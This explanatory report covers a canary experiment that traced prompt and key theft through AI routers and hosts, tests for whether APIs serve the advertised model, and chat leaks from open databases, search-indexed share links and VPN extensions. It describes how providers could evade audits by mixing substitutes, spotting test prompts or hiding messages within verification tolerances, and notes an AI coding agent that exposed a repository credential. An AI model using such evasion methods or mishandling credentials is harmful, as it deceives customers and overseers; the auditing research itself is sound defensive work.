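The prompts looked like ordinary requests, but each contained secrets that existed nowhere else. The team sent each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of an Ars Technica article on the experiment. The team used several kinds of bait, which signal their use in different ways.

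| Bait | What the researchers can see when someone uses it |
|---|---|
| AWS key | Which key someone used, when, and what they tried to do with it |
| Web address | A request to the researchers' server, with the visitor's internet address |
| Domain name | A lookup of the name, even if nobody then opens a page |
| Link to a private code repository | An attempt to open it |

The AWS keys worked, but there was nothing in the accounts to steal.

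A used secret shows that someone read the prompt, but not where on the route they read it. Moore's team narrowed this down by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and comparing which secrets came into use. Suppose resellers A and B both forward their requests to host H. If secrets from both routes come into use, H is the likeliest source. If only those sent through A do, suspicion falls on A. In general, if a single company is responsible,

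suspects = (companies on every leaking route) − (companies on any clean route)

The subtraction is the weaker half of this method, since the thief may have ignored the secrets sent along a route that looks clean. Sending many requests by each route helps. Suppose the researchers send 1,000 by each, and twelve keys from A's requests are later used but none from B's. If H were the source and the thief picked keys at random, all twelve would come from A's requests only about once in 4,000 cases. But a thief who copied a single afternoon's traffic might have caught mostly A's requests, so the researchers would also have to mix the two routes evenly over time.

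The comparison only works if the researchers know where each reseller sends its requests, which resellers rarely publish. The team therefore built a tool similar to traceroute, which lists the machines a message passes through on the internet. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the team's tool relied on nested error messages and image downloads. A reseller that receives an error from its supplier may wrap it in its own error, so the returned text can contain traces of several companies. If a prompt includes the web address of an image, some machine on the route has to download the image, which reveals that machine's internet address.

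The researchers mapped roughly 2,000 routes this way. Hundreds of these routes included a system they could not identify, so it might be impossible to name the source of a leak on one of them.

### Keys copied from hosting companies

The most serious finding was that attackers had copied requests from at least three hosting companies. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the worst breach, attackers took about 200 of the planted AWS keys in the second half of October. Under30CEO writes that none of the three companies knew about the theft until Dragos told them.

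The attackers tested some of the keys within hours. They looked for stored files and then tried two AWS services that hold passwords and settings. They also tried to add their own users to the accounts, which could have let them back in after the owner cancelled the stolen key. In all, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. In November their tools included ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing program that investigators have linked to several recent attacks.

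The attackers also tried to switch on models in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) suggests why. It describes an earlier experiment in which the security company Permiso deliberately published one of its own AWS keys on GitHub. Within minutes, a service that sold sexual role-play chats began using the key, and over two days Permiso saw more than 75,000 successful requests to the models. The service's operator charged subscribers for the chats while Permiso paid for the models. Someone who steals a key from a prompt can therefore use it to supply the same kind of cheap access that resellers offer, and buyers then send their own prompts through it.

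Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so those keys could not have leaked from the model or its cache. Moore concluded that the attackers copied data at the point where requests enter the provider's systems. Dragos's bait prompts arrived there alongside real customers' prompts, and Cybernews reports that the attackers almost certainly copied both.

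### Resellers with ordinary logs

Moore also traced secrets to resellers on an inference marketplace, where several sellers offer access to the same models. On some marketplaces, the lowest bidder gets the traffic. Several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with standard logging functions, without exploiting a vulnerability or bypassing any control. According to UA.News, Moore concluded that some resellers logged the prompts and passed the data to people who later used the planted credentials.

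ChinaTalk had suspected that cheap resellers make money from their customers' logs. Moore's result supports part of this, since credentials sent through a reseller reached people who tried to exploit them. The reseller may have sold the logs, but an employee or an outside attacker may also have stolen them, and someone who can only monitor the planted credentials can't tell which happened.

### Visits to planted web addresses

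Stolen AWS keys were rare compared with visits to the planted web addresses. UA.News reports that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems visited the addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. Among requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*, a short Czech summary, names the laboratory as MiniMax and says the data reached it through Atlas Cloud, Novita, StreamLake and OpenRouter. Neither report quotes a reply from MiniMax.

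If the setting had kept the addresses from the laboratory, the share among marked requests would have been close to zero. The higher share among marked requests doesn't mean that the setting caused the visits, because the team may have sent more of these requests by routes or in weeks with frequent visits.

Some of the visits followed requests to American hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models. A customer may choose such a host to use a Chinese model without sending anything to China. If the host forwards the request to the laboratory, the answer looks the same, so the customer has no reason to suspect it.

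Only a program would visit so large a share of the addresses, but its purpose is unclear. It might check links for malware, collect pages as training data, or fetch a page so that the model can use it in its answer. A program that opens a link as the request arrives doesn't have to store anything, but if the visit comes much later, somebody must have kept at least the address. Some visits to addresses in zero-retention requests came days after the request, according to IT之家's *近 200 万条请求揭开 AI 隐私漏洞*, a Chinese summary of the Ars Technica article. Cybernews reports others that came months after the only request containing the address.

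One planted link eventually appeared in a company's internal chat in China. Whether an employee or an automated system posted it, the text had by then travelled well beyond the machines that answer requests.

### What zero data retention binds

Moore's explanation is that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". Suppose the developer sets the zero-retention option in her agent's requests. The router then sends them only to providers that have promised not to store prompts. This promise is a contract term or a published policy, and nothing in the request enforces it. If the provider forwards the request to a supplier, the supplier may not receive the option and may not have promised anyone on the route that it won't store prompts.

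The promise also covers only storage, so it doesn't stop an attacker from copying the prompt while the provider's server processes it. The developer may not know which provider made the promise. 一色 explains in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと* that OpenRouter picks the provider by price and availability unless the customer fixes one. Two identical requests can thus go to different companies. A zero-retention setting narrows the choice, but the developer still can't tell from it which company received a particular request.

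### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter said the leaks occurred at its providers and that its own systems had not suffered a breach. It removed three of the providers, notified customers who might be affected, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is OpenRouter's term for a model as served by a particular provider. Some endpoints lost the label only as a precaution, so not all 125 are known to have leaked.

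An endpoint has to pass a validation to get the label back. OpenRouter also plans to use Dragos's method permanently, planting canaries to find out where its providers forward requests. This should work well for detecting forwarding mistakes, which affect requests whether or not anyone is testing, but less well against a provider that can recognise a test.

Reports differ on which three providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* both name Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine writes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed providers, and that nothing links the disclosures Together AI, Phala and Novita published to the removals.

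The two reports that name the removed providers aren't independent, because both rely on an article by BleepingComputer, a security news site. ENTER.CO also lists OpenRouter's official statement as a source, which makes its version somewhat more credible, but a reporter could easily have assumed that the three removed providers were the three companies that published disclosures at the same time. It is therefore safer to treat the identity of the removed providers as unsettled. The three companies themselves disclosed that they had exposed prompts.

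### Three causes

ENTER.CO gives the fullest account of what the companies disclosed.

| Company | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a repository credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts | Samples from June and July for MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that processed requests from OpenRouter, and obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines | Requests for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
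| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own API | Some requests for MiniMax models from 28 May to 11 November, including ones from OpenRouter |

A strict zero-retention policy would have prevented the leak at Together AI, because the outsider could only download prompts the company had stored. It would have made little difference at Phala if the attacker copied requests as the server processed them. Novita could have deleted every prompt on its own machines and still sent copies to MiniMax for five and a half months.

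Novita's error also fits what Moore observed from outside. It would explain how a request sent to a hosting company under a zero-retention label could lead to a visit from the laboratory that made the model, but not why the laboratory's systems opened the links.

Only Together AI and Phala describe a theft by an outsider. Dragos found that attackers copied requests from at least three hosting companies. If that is right, at least one of them is probably not among the three that published these accounts. Phala's dates match the theft of the 200 keys in the second half of October, but this alone doesn't show that the keys were stolen from Phala.

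A fourth provider, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models from OpenRouter while it completed security tests, and referred to an incident involving a third party. All four companies say they are strengthening their controls and their policies on retention or deletion, and they advise customers to replace any secrets that may have been in the exposed prompts.

### Phala's enclaves

The breach at Phala differs from the others because Phala sells inference in enclaves, which are supposed to keep prompts secret even from the machine's operator. Phala lists the model in question, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, as running in an enclave on graphics processors. It offers customers signed receipts and remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program is running.

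The breach would be a serious failure of the product if the attacker got into an attested enclave. But the server may instead have been an ordinary machine that decrypted requests before passing them to the enclave, or a machine that Phala had never attested. The published details fit all three possibilities, so the incident is not usable as evidence for or against enclaves until it is clear which machines the attacker reached and what ran on them.

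Attestation might not have helped OpenRouter's customers in any case. In its listing, Phala tells customers to use a verified client, a program that checks the attestation, the connection and the receipt. OpenRouter's customers connect to OpenRouter, not to Phala, so their own programs can't check OpenRouter's connection to Phala in this way. OpenRouter could check that connection, but it would still see the prompt.

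A separate incident at Phala, on 31 May and 1 June 2026, shows that secrets can leave an enclave even when its hardware protects it from the operator as intended. An attacker exploited a flaw in the API that manages Phala's enclave machines to replace the start-up script on other customers' machines. Saving the change restarted each machine, which then ran the new script and sent its secrets to the attacker's server. Phala says the flaw affected only machines that used one of its two key-management systems and did not affect the attestation chain.

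### What the bait could not catch

The experiment detects only readers who use what they find. Suppose someone reads *n* of the planted prompts and uses each secret with probability *u*, independently of the others. The chance that the researchers notice is

1 − (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the reader tries one secret in 1,000, the researchers have a 63% chance of noticing after 1,000 prompts and a 99% chance after 5,000, which is the main advantage of sending so many. If the reader never tries a secret, the researchers notice nothing however many prompts they send. The test would therefore miss a company that trained a model on the prompts, or a spy who wanted source code and ignored the keys. It might also miss a careful thief who recognised a key as bait.

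The experiment therefore gives no overall rate of theft. The 200 keys stolen in the worst breach amount to about one for every 10,000 prompts in the whole experiment, but this figure means little. It leaves out the other two breaches and the keys that attackers copied but never tried. The team also chose its routes to examine many of them, so a route with few customers could receive as many test prompts as a popular one.

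The amount of real traffic at risk is also hard to estimate. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, the model in Phala's disclosure, was the fourth most used on OpenRouter in the week ending 6 September. It processed 12.4 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the total that 一色 read from OpenRouter's charts. But Phala may not have been a large supplier of the model, and its confirmed exposure lasted two days.

In other respects, the evidence is stronger than that from most tests of commercial services. When someone uses a stolen key to search an AWS account, an innocent explanation is unlikely, which isn't true of an odd answer or a suspicious token count. Providers also confirmed in their disclosures that they had lost stored prompts, had a server compromised and forwarded requests to a company the customer hadn't chosen.

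### Choosing the route

Moore's advice is based on the length of the chain of companies that handle a prompt. A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to trust any outside operator with its prompts, but must pay for the hardware. Buying directly from a large provider is cheaper and leaves one company and one policy to examine. A customer who prefers a router can name the providers it may use, avoid reseller marketplaces, and test whether the privacy settings change where requests go. Customers can also plant their own canaries.

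A filter that removes anything resembling a key would have protected the developer's cloud key if it had run before the request left her company. Such filters can't detect a confidential plan or an unusual password.

Network Security Magazine recommends replacing any secrets sent through third-party AI hosts since July, when Dragos began its experiment. But Together AI's stolen samples go back to June and Novita's routing error to 28 May, so customers of those two companies should replace secrets sent since those earlier dates.

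## Statistical tests of whether an API serves the named model

Novita's routing error sent customers' prompts to another company, but a MiniMax model still answered them. Other customers may get answers from a different model than the one they requested and paid for. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a provider can substitute a smaller model from the same family, a quantised version (one with rounded weights), a fine-tuned variant or another company's model. It may do so to save money or only to cope with heavy demand.

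Model substitution is tampering with the request, even if every byte of the answer arrives intact. A developer's request names a model, and a router replaces the name or the provider ignores it. She may have chosen a large model because it writes safer code, and she will trust the patch without knowing that a small model wrote it. A signed response doesn't protect her from a dishonest provider, because the provider can sign a false model name.

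### Comparing two sets of answers

Models generate text partly at random, so the same model usually gives different answers when it is sent the same prompt twice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares many answers from the API with many from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the developer asks her own copy of an open-weight model to name a colour ten times, and gets "blue" eight times and "red" twice. The API answers "blue" twice and "red" eight times. Let *s* be the share of pairs of answers that match. Among the reference answers (R), 58 of the 90 ordered pairs match, and the same is true among the API's answers (A). Between the two sets, 32 of 100 pairs match. The distance between the sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

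MMD = *s*<sub>RR</sub> + *s*<sub>AA</sub> − 2*s*<sub>RA</sub> = 0.644 + 0.644 − 0.64 ≈ 0.65

If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero on average. To see how large it could get by chance, she pools all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recomputes the distance. Only 2.3% of all possible splits give a distance of 0.65 or more, so at the usual 5% threshold she concludes that the API differs from her copy. If the API had answered "blue" three times instead of twice, the figure would have been 7.0%, and the API would have passed the test.

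For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11 as different from the published models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, but Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the published model's, which a lower temperature (the setting that controls how random word choice is) could explain.

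Together AI passed every test even though it had said that it quantised models, so the test may miss mild compression. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

### Mixing and evasion

A provider can hide a substitution by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If the API in the colour example did this for one request in five, it would answer "blue" 68% of the time instead of 80%, and ten answers would be too few to reveal the difference. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, one answer in five came from an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the test flagged the mixture only about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider. More samples would help, but they cost more. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes such small shares as the economically relevant case, because the provider saves money while leaving most answers unchanged.

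Simpler checks did worse. Asking a model for its name fails if a hidden instruction tells it to give a different one. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to distinguish quantised models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A standard knowledge test barely separated the two versions of Llama-3-70B, which scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantised.

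A provider could also recognise an audit, for instance by its benchmark questions or repeated prompts, and send only those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant to avoid this. It takes prompts from real users' conversations and sends each one to the API only once. The test also runs each prompt 100 times on the reference copy, then ranks all the answers, including the API's, by how predictable their words are under the reference model. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so answers that cluster in one part of the ranking over 100 prompts indicate that the models differ.

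This test flagged Llama-3.2-3B at Nebius in 96% of trials and at Novita in 99%, compared with 9% for an unmodified copy on a different processor. Neither it nor the other methods in the comparison could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The test by Gao and colleagues compares text position by position, and it flagged Mistral at Hugging Face in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. They haven't tested their own method against a provider that knows how it works.

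### Closed models at unofficial resellers

Nobody outside the company that makes a closed model has a reference copy, but an auditor can compare a reseller with the official API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this between September and December 2025 for cheap, unofficial services of the kind described earlier. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models at each of three services using LLMmap, a program that sends set questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers.

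At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. One service responded to a request for GPT-4o mini with answers most like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two services answered requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model in the style of its non-reasoning model.

In a local trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 results would be a false alarm. But the trial covered only three honest and three dishonest set-ups, and some of the market results are hard to believe. At two services, LLMmap matched GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, yet the services' accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API's. A model that small could hardly come so close to GPT-5, so either the services used several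 models or LLMmap was wrong. In two other cases, LLMmap identified a larger model than the customer had ordered, which a seller trying to save money has little reason to supply.

Passing an identity check doesn't guarantee the expected quality either. All three services passed the check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the right model but reduced or disabled its reasoning. Since all three had nearly the same accuracy, they may also have shared a supplier.

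### Changes over time

An auditor can compare a closed model's official API only with that API's own earlier behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities that the service reported for the first token of the answer. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but their averages shift if the model changes. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter reported these probabilities.

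Researchers followed 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes that no provider had announced, 34 of which affected open-weight models. Based on the reported observation times, open-weight endpoints had a suspected change about once a year on average, and closed ones about once every four years. The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

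These changes may have honest causes, such as new processors, a software update or a bug fix, and the method can't distinguish them from a switch to a cheaper model. It would also miss a substitution that was already in place when monitoring began.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for services that report no probabilities. It uses prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie and stops the alternation. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them. As an example of degraded answers without any intent to deceive, they cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025, which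 affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

### Honest differences in settings

An endpoint can also serve the right model with settings that differ from the auditor's. *API-TAIL* lists temperature, limits on which tokens the model may choose, penalties for repetition and default system prompts, most of which providers do not document. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often an audit flagged such differences.

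| Difference from the reference | Audits that flagged it |
|---|---|
| Same model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Same model, much higher temperature | 30% |
| Same model, temperature zero | 60% |
| Same model, different reasoning effort | 61% |
| Different model | 78% |

The paper concludes that its audit flags substitutions but not honest adjustments. This holds for small changes in temperature, but changing how long the model reasons triggered the audit almost as often as substituting a different model. Whether that is a false alarm depends on what the customer was promised, since someone who paid for long reasoning would want to know if the provider had shortened it.

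### Recomputing an answer

If the provider cooperates, a verifier with the same weights can check a single answer by running the model on it. This is usually faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider sends a short code along with the answer. The code contains the positions and values of the largest numbers in the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes while producing its output. The verifier computes the same list with the named model and compares it with the code. A provider that had used a different model would fail the check because its numbers would be different.

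A provider could save some money by writing the answer with a small model, then running the larger model it claims to serve over the finished text to produce the numbers that a test checks. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check that makes this harder by using the seed, the starting value from which a computer derives its random choices. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed and settings, the verifier can work out which token the named model should have chosen at each step. Text from a small model would often depart from those choices.

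Neither check can require an exact match, because processors round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a processor that keeps three significant digits and adds 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1000, because it rounds 1004 down to 1000 each time. If it adds 4 + 4 first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that graphics processors differ in their rounding and in the order in which they add, so the same model, input and seed can give different outputs on different machines. Other customers' requests can also affect the output if the server processes them in the same batch. Cai and colleagues compared answers from several services with answers from local copies on 100 prompts, with the random choice of words switched off, and never found an exact match.

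TOPLOC therefore accepts an answer if the differences stay below set thresholds. Strict thresholds would produce false alarms about honest providers that use different hardware, while loose ones could let a lightly compressed model through. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) warns that a dishonest provider can exploit this tolerance, for example to hide messages in the output or run unreported computations. Cankaya proposes reproducing the rounding errors exactly, using software that imitates several types of NVIDIA processor. This removes the need for a tolerance, but the verifier must have detailed information about how the provider ran the request.

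### Checking a few answers at random

Recomputation detects mixing better than statistical tests do, because it examines each answer separately. If a provider substitutes 5% of its answers, a verifier that checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of checking at least one substitute. The provider must commit to all its answers before learning which ones the verifier will check, or it could use the right model for just those.

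A customer of a closed model can't recompute its answers, because only the provider has the weights. Cryptographic proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but they are slow. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) requires proofs for only a small random share of requests, and reports that this slows the service by less than 1%. Such a proof ties an answer to a particular set of weights, but the customer still has to trust the provider that these are the named model's weights. Attested inference in an enclave has the same limitation when the weights are secret.

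### One altered tool call

None of these methods is much use against a router that tampers rarely. Suppose the developer's router always uses the model she asked for, but in one of every 10,000 answers it swaps the package name in an install command. The statistical tests would almost certainly miss the change, because the other 9,999 answers are genuine.

A verifier that recomputed the altered answer would probably detect the change, since the model was unlikely to choose the attacker's package. But a verifier that checks 1% of answers has a 99% chance of missing that one, and a verifier that gets its answers directly from the provider would never receive the altered version. To stop the command, the agent would have to check every tool call before running it, which signed responses would allow.

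## Reports of conversations exposed by storage, sharing and display

Conversations can be exposed even when nobody interferes with the connection between the user and the model. A company may leave stored chats open to the internet, or a search engine may list chats that users meant to share with a few friends. A browser extension can copy a conversation from the user's screen, and an assistant can send private data to a stranger while displaying an answer.

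### Open databases

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, checked which systems of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek were reachable from the internet. Within minutes, they found a database that anyone could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including users' chats and API keys in plaintext. One request can produce many log entries, so the count doesn't show how many conversations the database exposed.

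The database also gave visitors full control, so a stranger could have altered or deleted records as well as read them. The researchers listed what it contained, ran no queries more intrusive than that, and told DeepSeek, which promptly closed it. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone else had found it first.

A less obvious mistake exposed the users of Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its maker, the Turkish company Codeway, stored users' data in Firebase, a Google service in which the developer writes rules about who may read what. A safe rule for chat histories would let a user *u* read a record *d* only if

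owner(*d*) = *u*

404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that Firebase makes it easy by default for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and that such a user could reach the app's storage. The app apparently checked whether users had signed in, but not whether the records they requested were their own. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes a simpler error, in which developers leave the access rules open to everyone. Either error would have let strangers read the chats.

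The independent researcher who found the flaw, known only as Harry, said he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. In some messages, people asked how to kill themselves painlessly. In *iOS Apps Have Been Leaking Users' Information. Here’s How to Stop It*, Volvoikar (2026) reports 380 million messages and over 18 million users. The counts may cover different things, because the flaw also exposed users of Codeway's other apps.

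The sample Harry extracted contained a million messages from 60,000 users, or about 17 per user. That average falls between the 12 and 21 implied by the two sets of totals. The sample makes an exposure of this size plausible, but doesn't show which set of totals is right.

According to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, Codeway learned of the problem on 20 January 2026 and fixed it in all its apps within hours. Nobody has established whether anyone besides Harry copied the data.

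302.ai, a Hong Kong-based service, sells access to many companies' models. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the service left a storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud open to the public, probably by accident. The 17.6 million files took up 22.72 terabytes, nearly all of it images, video and audio. They also included over 144,000 chat logs and more than 26,000 archives containing conversations and the files users had uploaded. Some logs contained home addresses and dates of birth.

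Some chats came from a sex doll company's customer support chatbot. The people who wrote to it had chosen that company but had probably never heard of 302.ai. They were in the same position as the developer whose employer forwards her requests to a commercial router.

Cybernews found the files on 2 August 2026, told 302.ai on 11 August and saw on 8 September that they were no longer public. They may therefore have stayed public for up to 37 days after Cybernews found them. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals downloaded them.

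Strangers can sometimes find an open database with a search engine. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, published in Today's General Counsel, describes such a case at Vyro AI, which makes image and chat apps. Search engines had indexed its database as early as February 2025, potentially months before researchers found it. The database held only a few days of logs, but these included access tokens, which are strings a service uses to recognize a logged-in user. With a stolen token, an attacker could have opened the user's account and read older chats that weren't in the logs.

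Closing a database stops further access but doesn't delete copies people have already made, so the damage depends heavily on how much data the company kept. The open files at Chat & Ask AI contained each user's complete chat history. A company that deleted chats after a week would have exposed only a week of them.

### Share links in search results

Most chatbots have a share button that copies a conversation to its own web address, so the user can send someone the link. Readers don't need to log in, and they can't see anything else in the user's account.

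In the summer of 2025, people discovered that Google was listing shared ChatGPT conversations. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that there were almost 100,000 of them. ChatGPT's share window had a box users could tick to let search engines find the chat. OpenAI removed the option in August, saying it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

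Claude had no such box, but some of its shared chats appeared in search results anyway. Martin (2025), in *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search*, reported just under 600 such chats in September 2025. It happened again in July 2026, when Reddit users found that a search phrase brought up a long list of chats. *Think before you link* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites reports of more than 200 conversations. According to WIRED, Bing was still showing "about 612 results" after the chats had disappeared from Google.

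The chats ranged from programming to erotica. Some reportedly included names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone who read those keys could have taken the money, though Nolan mentions no theft. TechCrunch journalists also found medical material, internal company documents and files with the names and phone numbers of primary school children.

The Claude leaks were much smaller than the ChatGPT leak, probably because ChatGPT offered an option to have search engines list a chat. Anthropic had tried to keep search engines out, but the method it used doesn't work.

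### Crawling and indexing

A search engine uses a crawler to read web pages, then indexes pages by adding them to the collection it uses to answer searches. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to visit certain addresses, but Google's *Robots.txt Introduction and Guide* warns that this is not a way to keep a page out of search results.

Suppose a user posts a link to a shared chat on a public forum, and Google's crawler is allowed to open the forum but not the chat. The crawler can still find the chat's address on the forum, and Google can then list that address with the link's text in search results.

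A website can keep a page out of search results with noindex, an instruction placed in the page or in the HTTP header sent with it. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, the search engine then drops the page from its results even if other sites link to it. But the crawler has to open the page to read the instruction, so noindex doesn't work if the site's robots.txt file blocks the crawler from that page.

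| Does robots.txt let the crawler in? | Does the page carry noindex? | What Google can show if another site links to the page |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The address and text from the page |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | No | The address, without a description |
| No | Yes | The address, without a description, because the crawler can't read the noindex |

Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* examined Claude's shared chats on 27 July 2026. Anthropic's server sent an instruction equivalent to noindex with each chat, but robots.txt stopped crawlers from opening the chats and reading that instruction. To keep the chats out of Google's results, Anthropic would have had to let Google's crawler open them.

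The robots.txt rule had been in place since at least September 2025, according to WIRED. Search Engine Journal couldn't establish whether the noindex instruction was already there when Google first listed the chats, and several news reports said it was missing. Even if it was there, the robots.txt rule would have prevented Google from reading it. The robots.txt rule didn't cover artifacts, the documents and small apps that people build in Claude, and some of these also appeared in search results.

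If Google followed its own guide, its results showed the chats' addresses but not their text. A search for someone's name would then have missed a chat that mentioned them, unless the name also appeared in the link. This may be why people found the chats by searching for all pages under Claude's sharing address.

Both robots.txt and noindex are requests, and a crawler can ignore them. Google recommends a password for pages that must stay private. A password would also keep out an uninvited reader who obtained the link.

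### Anthropic's and Google's positions

Anthropic says that users control what they share. A spokesperson said that the company doesn't give search engines lists of shared chats and that the links "are not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) also reports Anthropic's explanation that a chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where a search engine can see it, such as on a forum or social media. Google's spokesman replied that website owners, not search engines, decide which pages are public, and that Google follows the controls it gives them.

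Search engines showed only a few hundred shared chats, which is consistent with Anthropic's account of how the links got out. They would probably have shown far more if they had received a full list. But someone who posts a link for the members of a small forum may not expect it to appear on Google. TechSpot points out that Claude users were told "anyone with the link" could view a chat, but were not clearly warned about search engines.

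Google's position is also consistent with its published rules. Anthropic was the only party that could change both the warning and the instructions to crawlers, and it had known since the previous September that shared chats could appear in search results. It is therefore more responsible for the second leak than its statement suggests.

When Nolan wrote, the chats no longer appeared in Google's results, but many of the links still worked. In Claude's settings, users can disable a link, but they must withdraw any artifact separately. Neither step deletes copies that others have made. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that a researcher found such copies on the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages.

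### Browser extensions

In December 2025, the security company Koi used its own scanning software to look for browser extensions that could copy AI chats from the page and send them elsewhere. One of the top results was Urban VPN Proxy, which had more than six million users in Google's Chrome store and an average rating of 4.7 stars.

A VPN sends a user's internet traffic through another company's servers, often to hide it from the local network or internet provider. This one also collected conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, even when the VPN was switched off. Koi found the same behaviour in three more Chrome extensions and in the Microsoft Edge versions of all four.

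| Product | Chrome and Edge users combined | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Urban VPN Proxy | 7.3 million | 91.2% |
| 1ClickVPN Proxy | 636,000 | 7.9% |
| Urban Browser Guard | 53,000 | 0.7% |
| Urban Ad Blocker | 16,000 | 0.2% |

These figures, based on the counts in The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats*, add up to just over eight million. That total is an upper limit on the number of people affected, because some people may have installed two of the extensions and others may never have used a chatbot in that browser.

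CyberInsider's *Free VPN Chrome extensions with 8 million downloads log AI chats* reports that the publisher began collecting AI chats through an automatic update in July 2025. People who had already installed an extension had no chance to refuse, and nobody could turn off the collection and still use the extension. The privacy policy mentioned the collection. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls this a grey area, because the company had technically disclosed something that most users would never knowingly accept.

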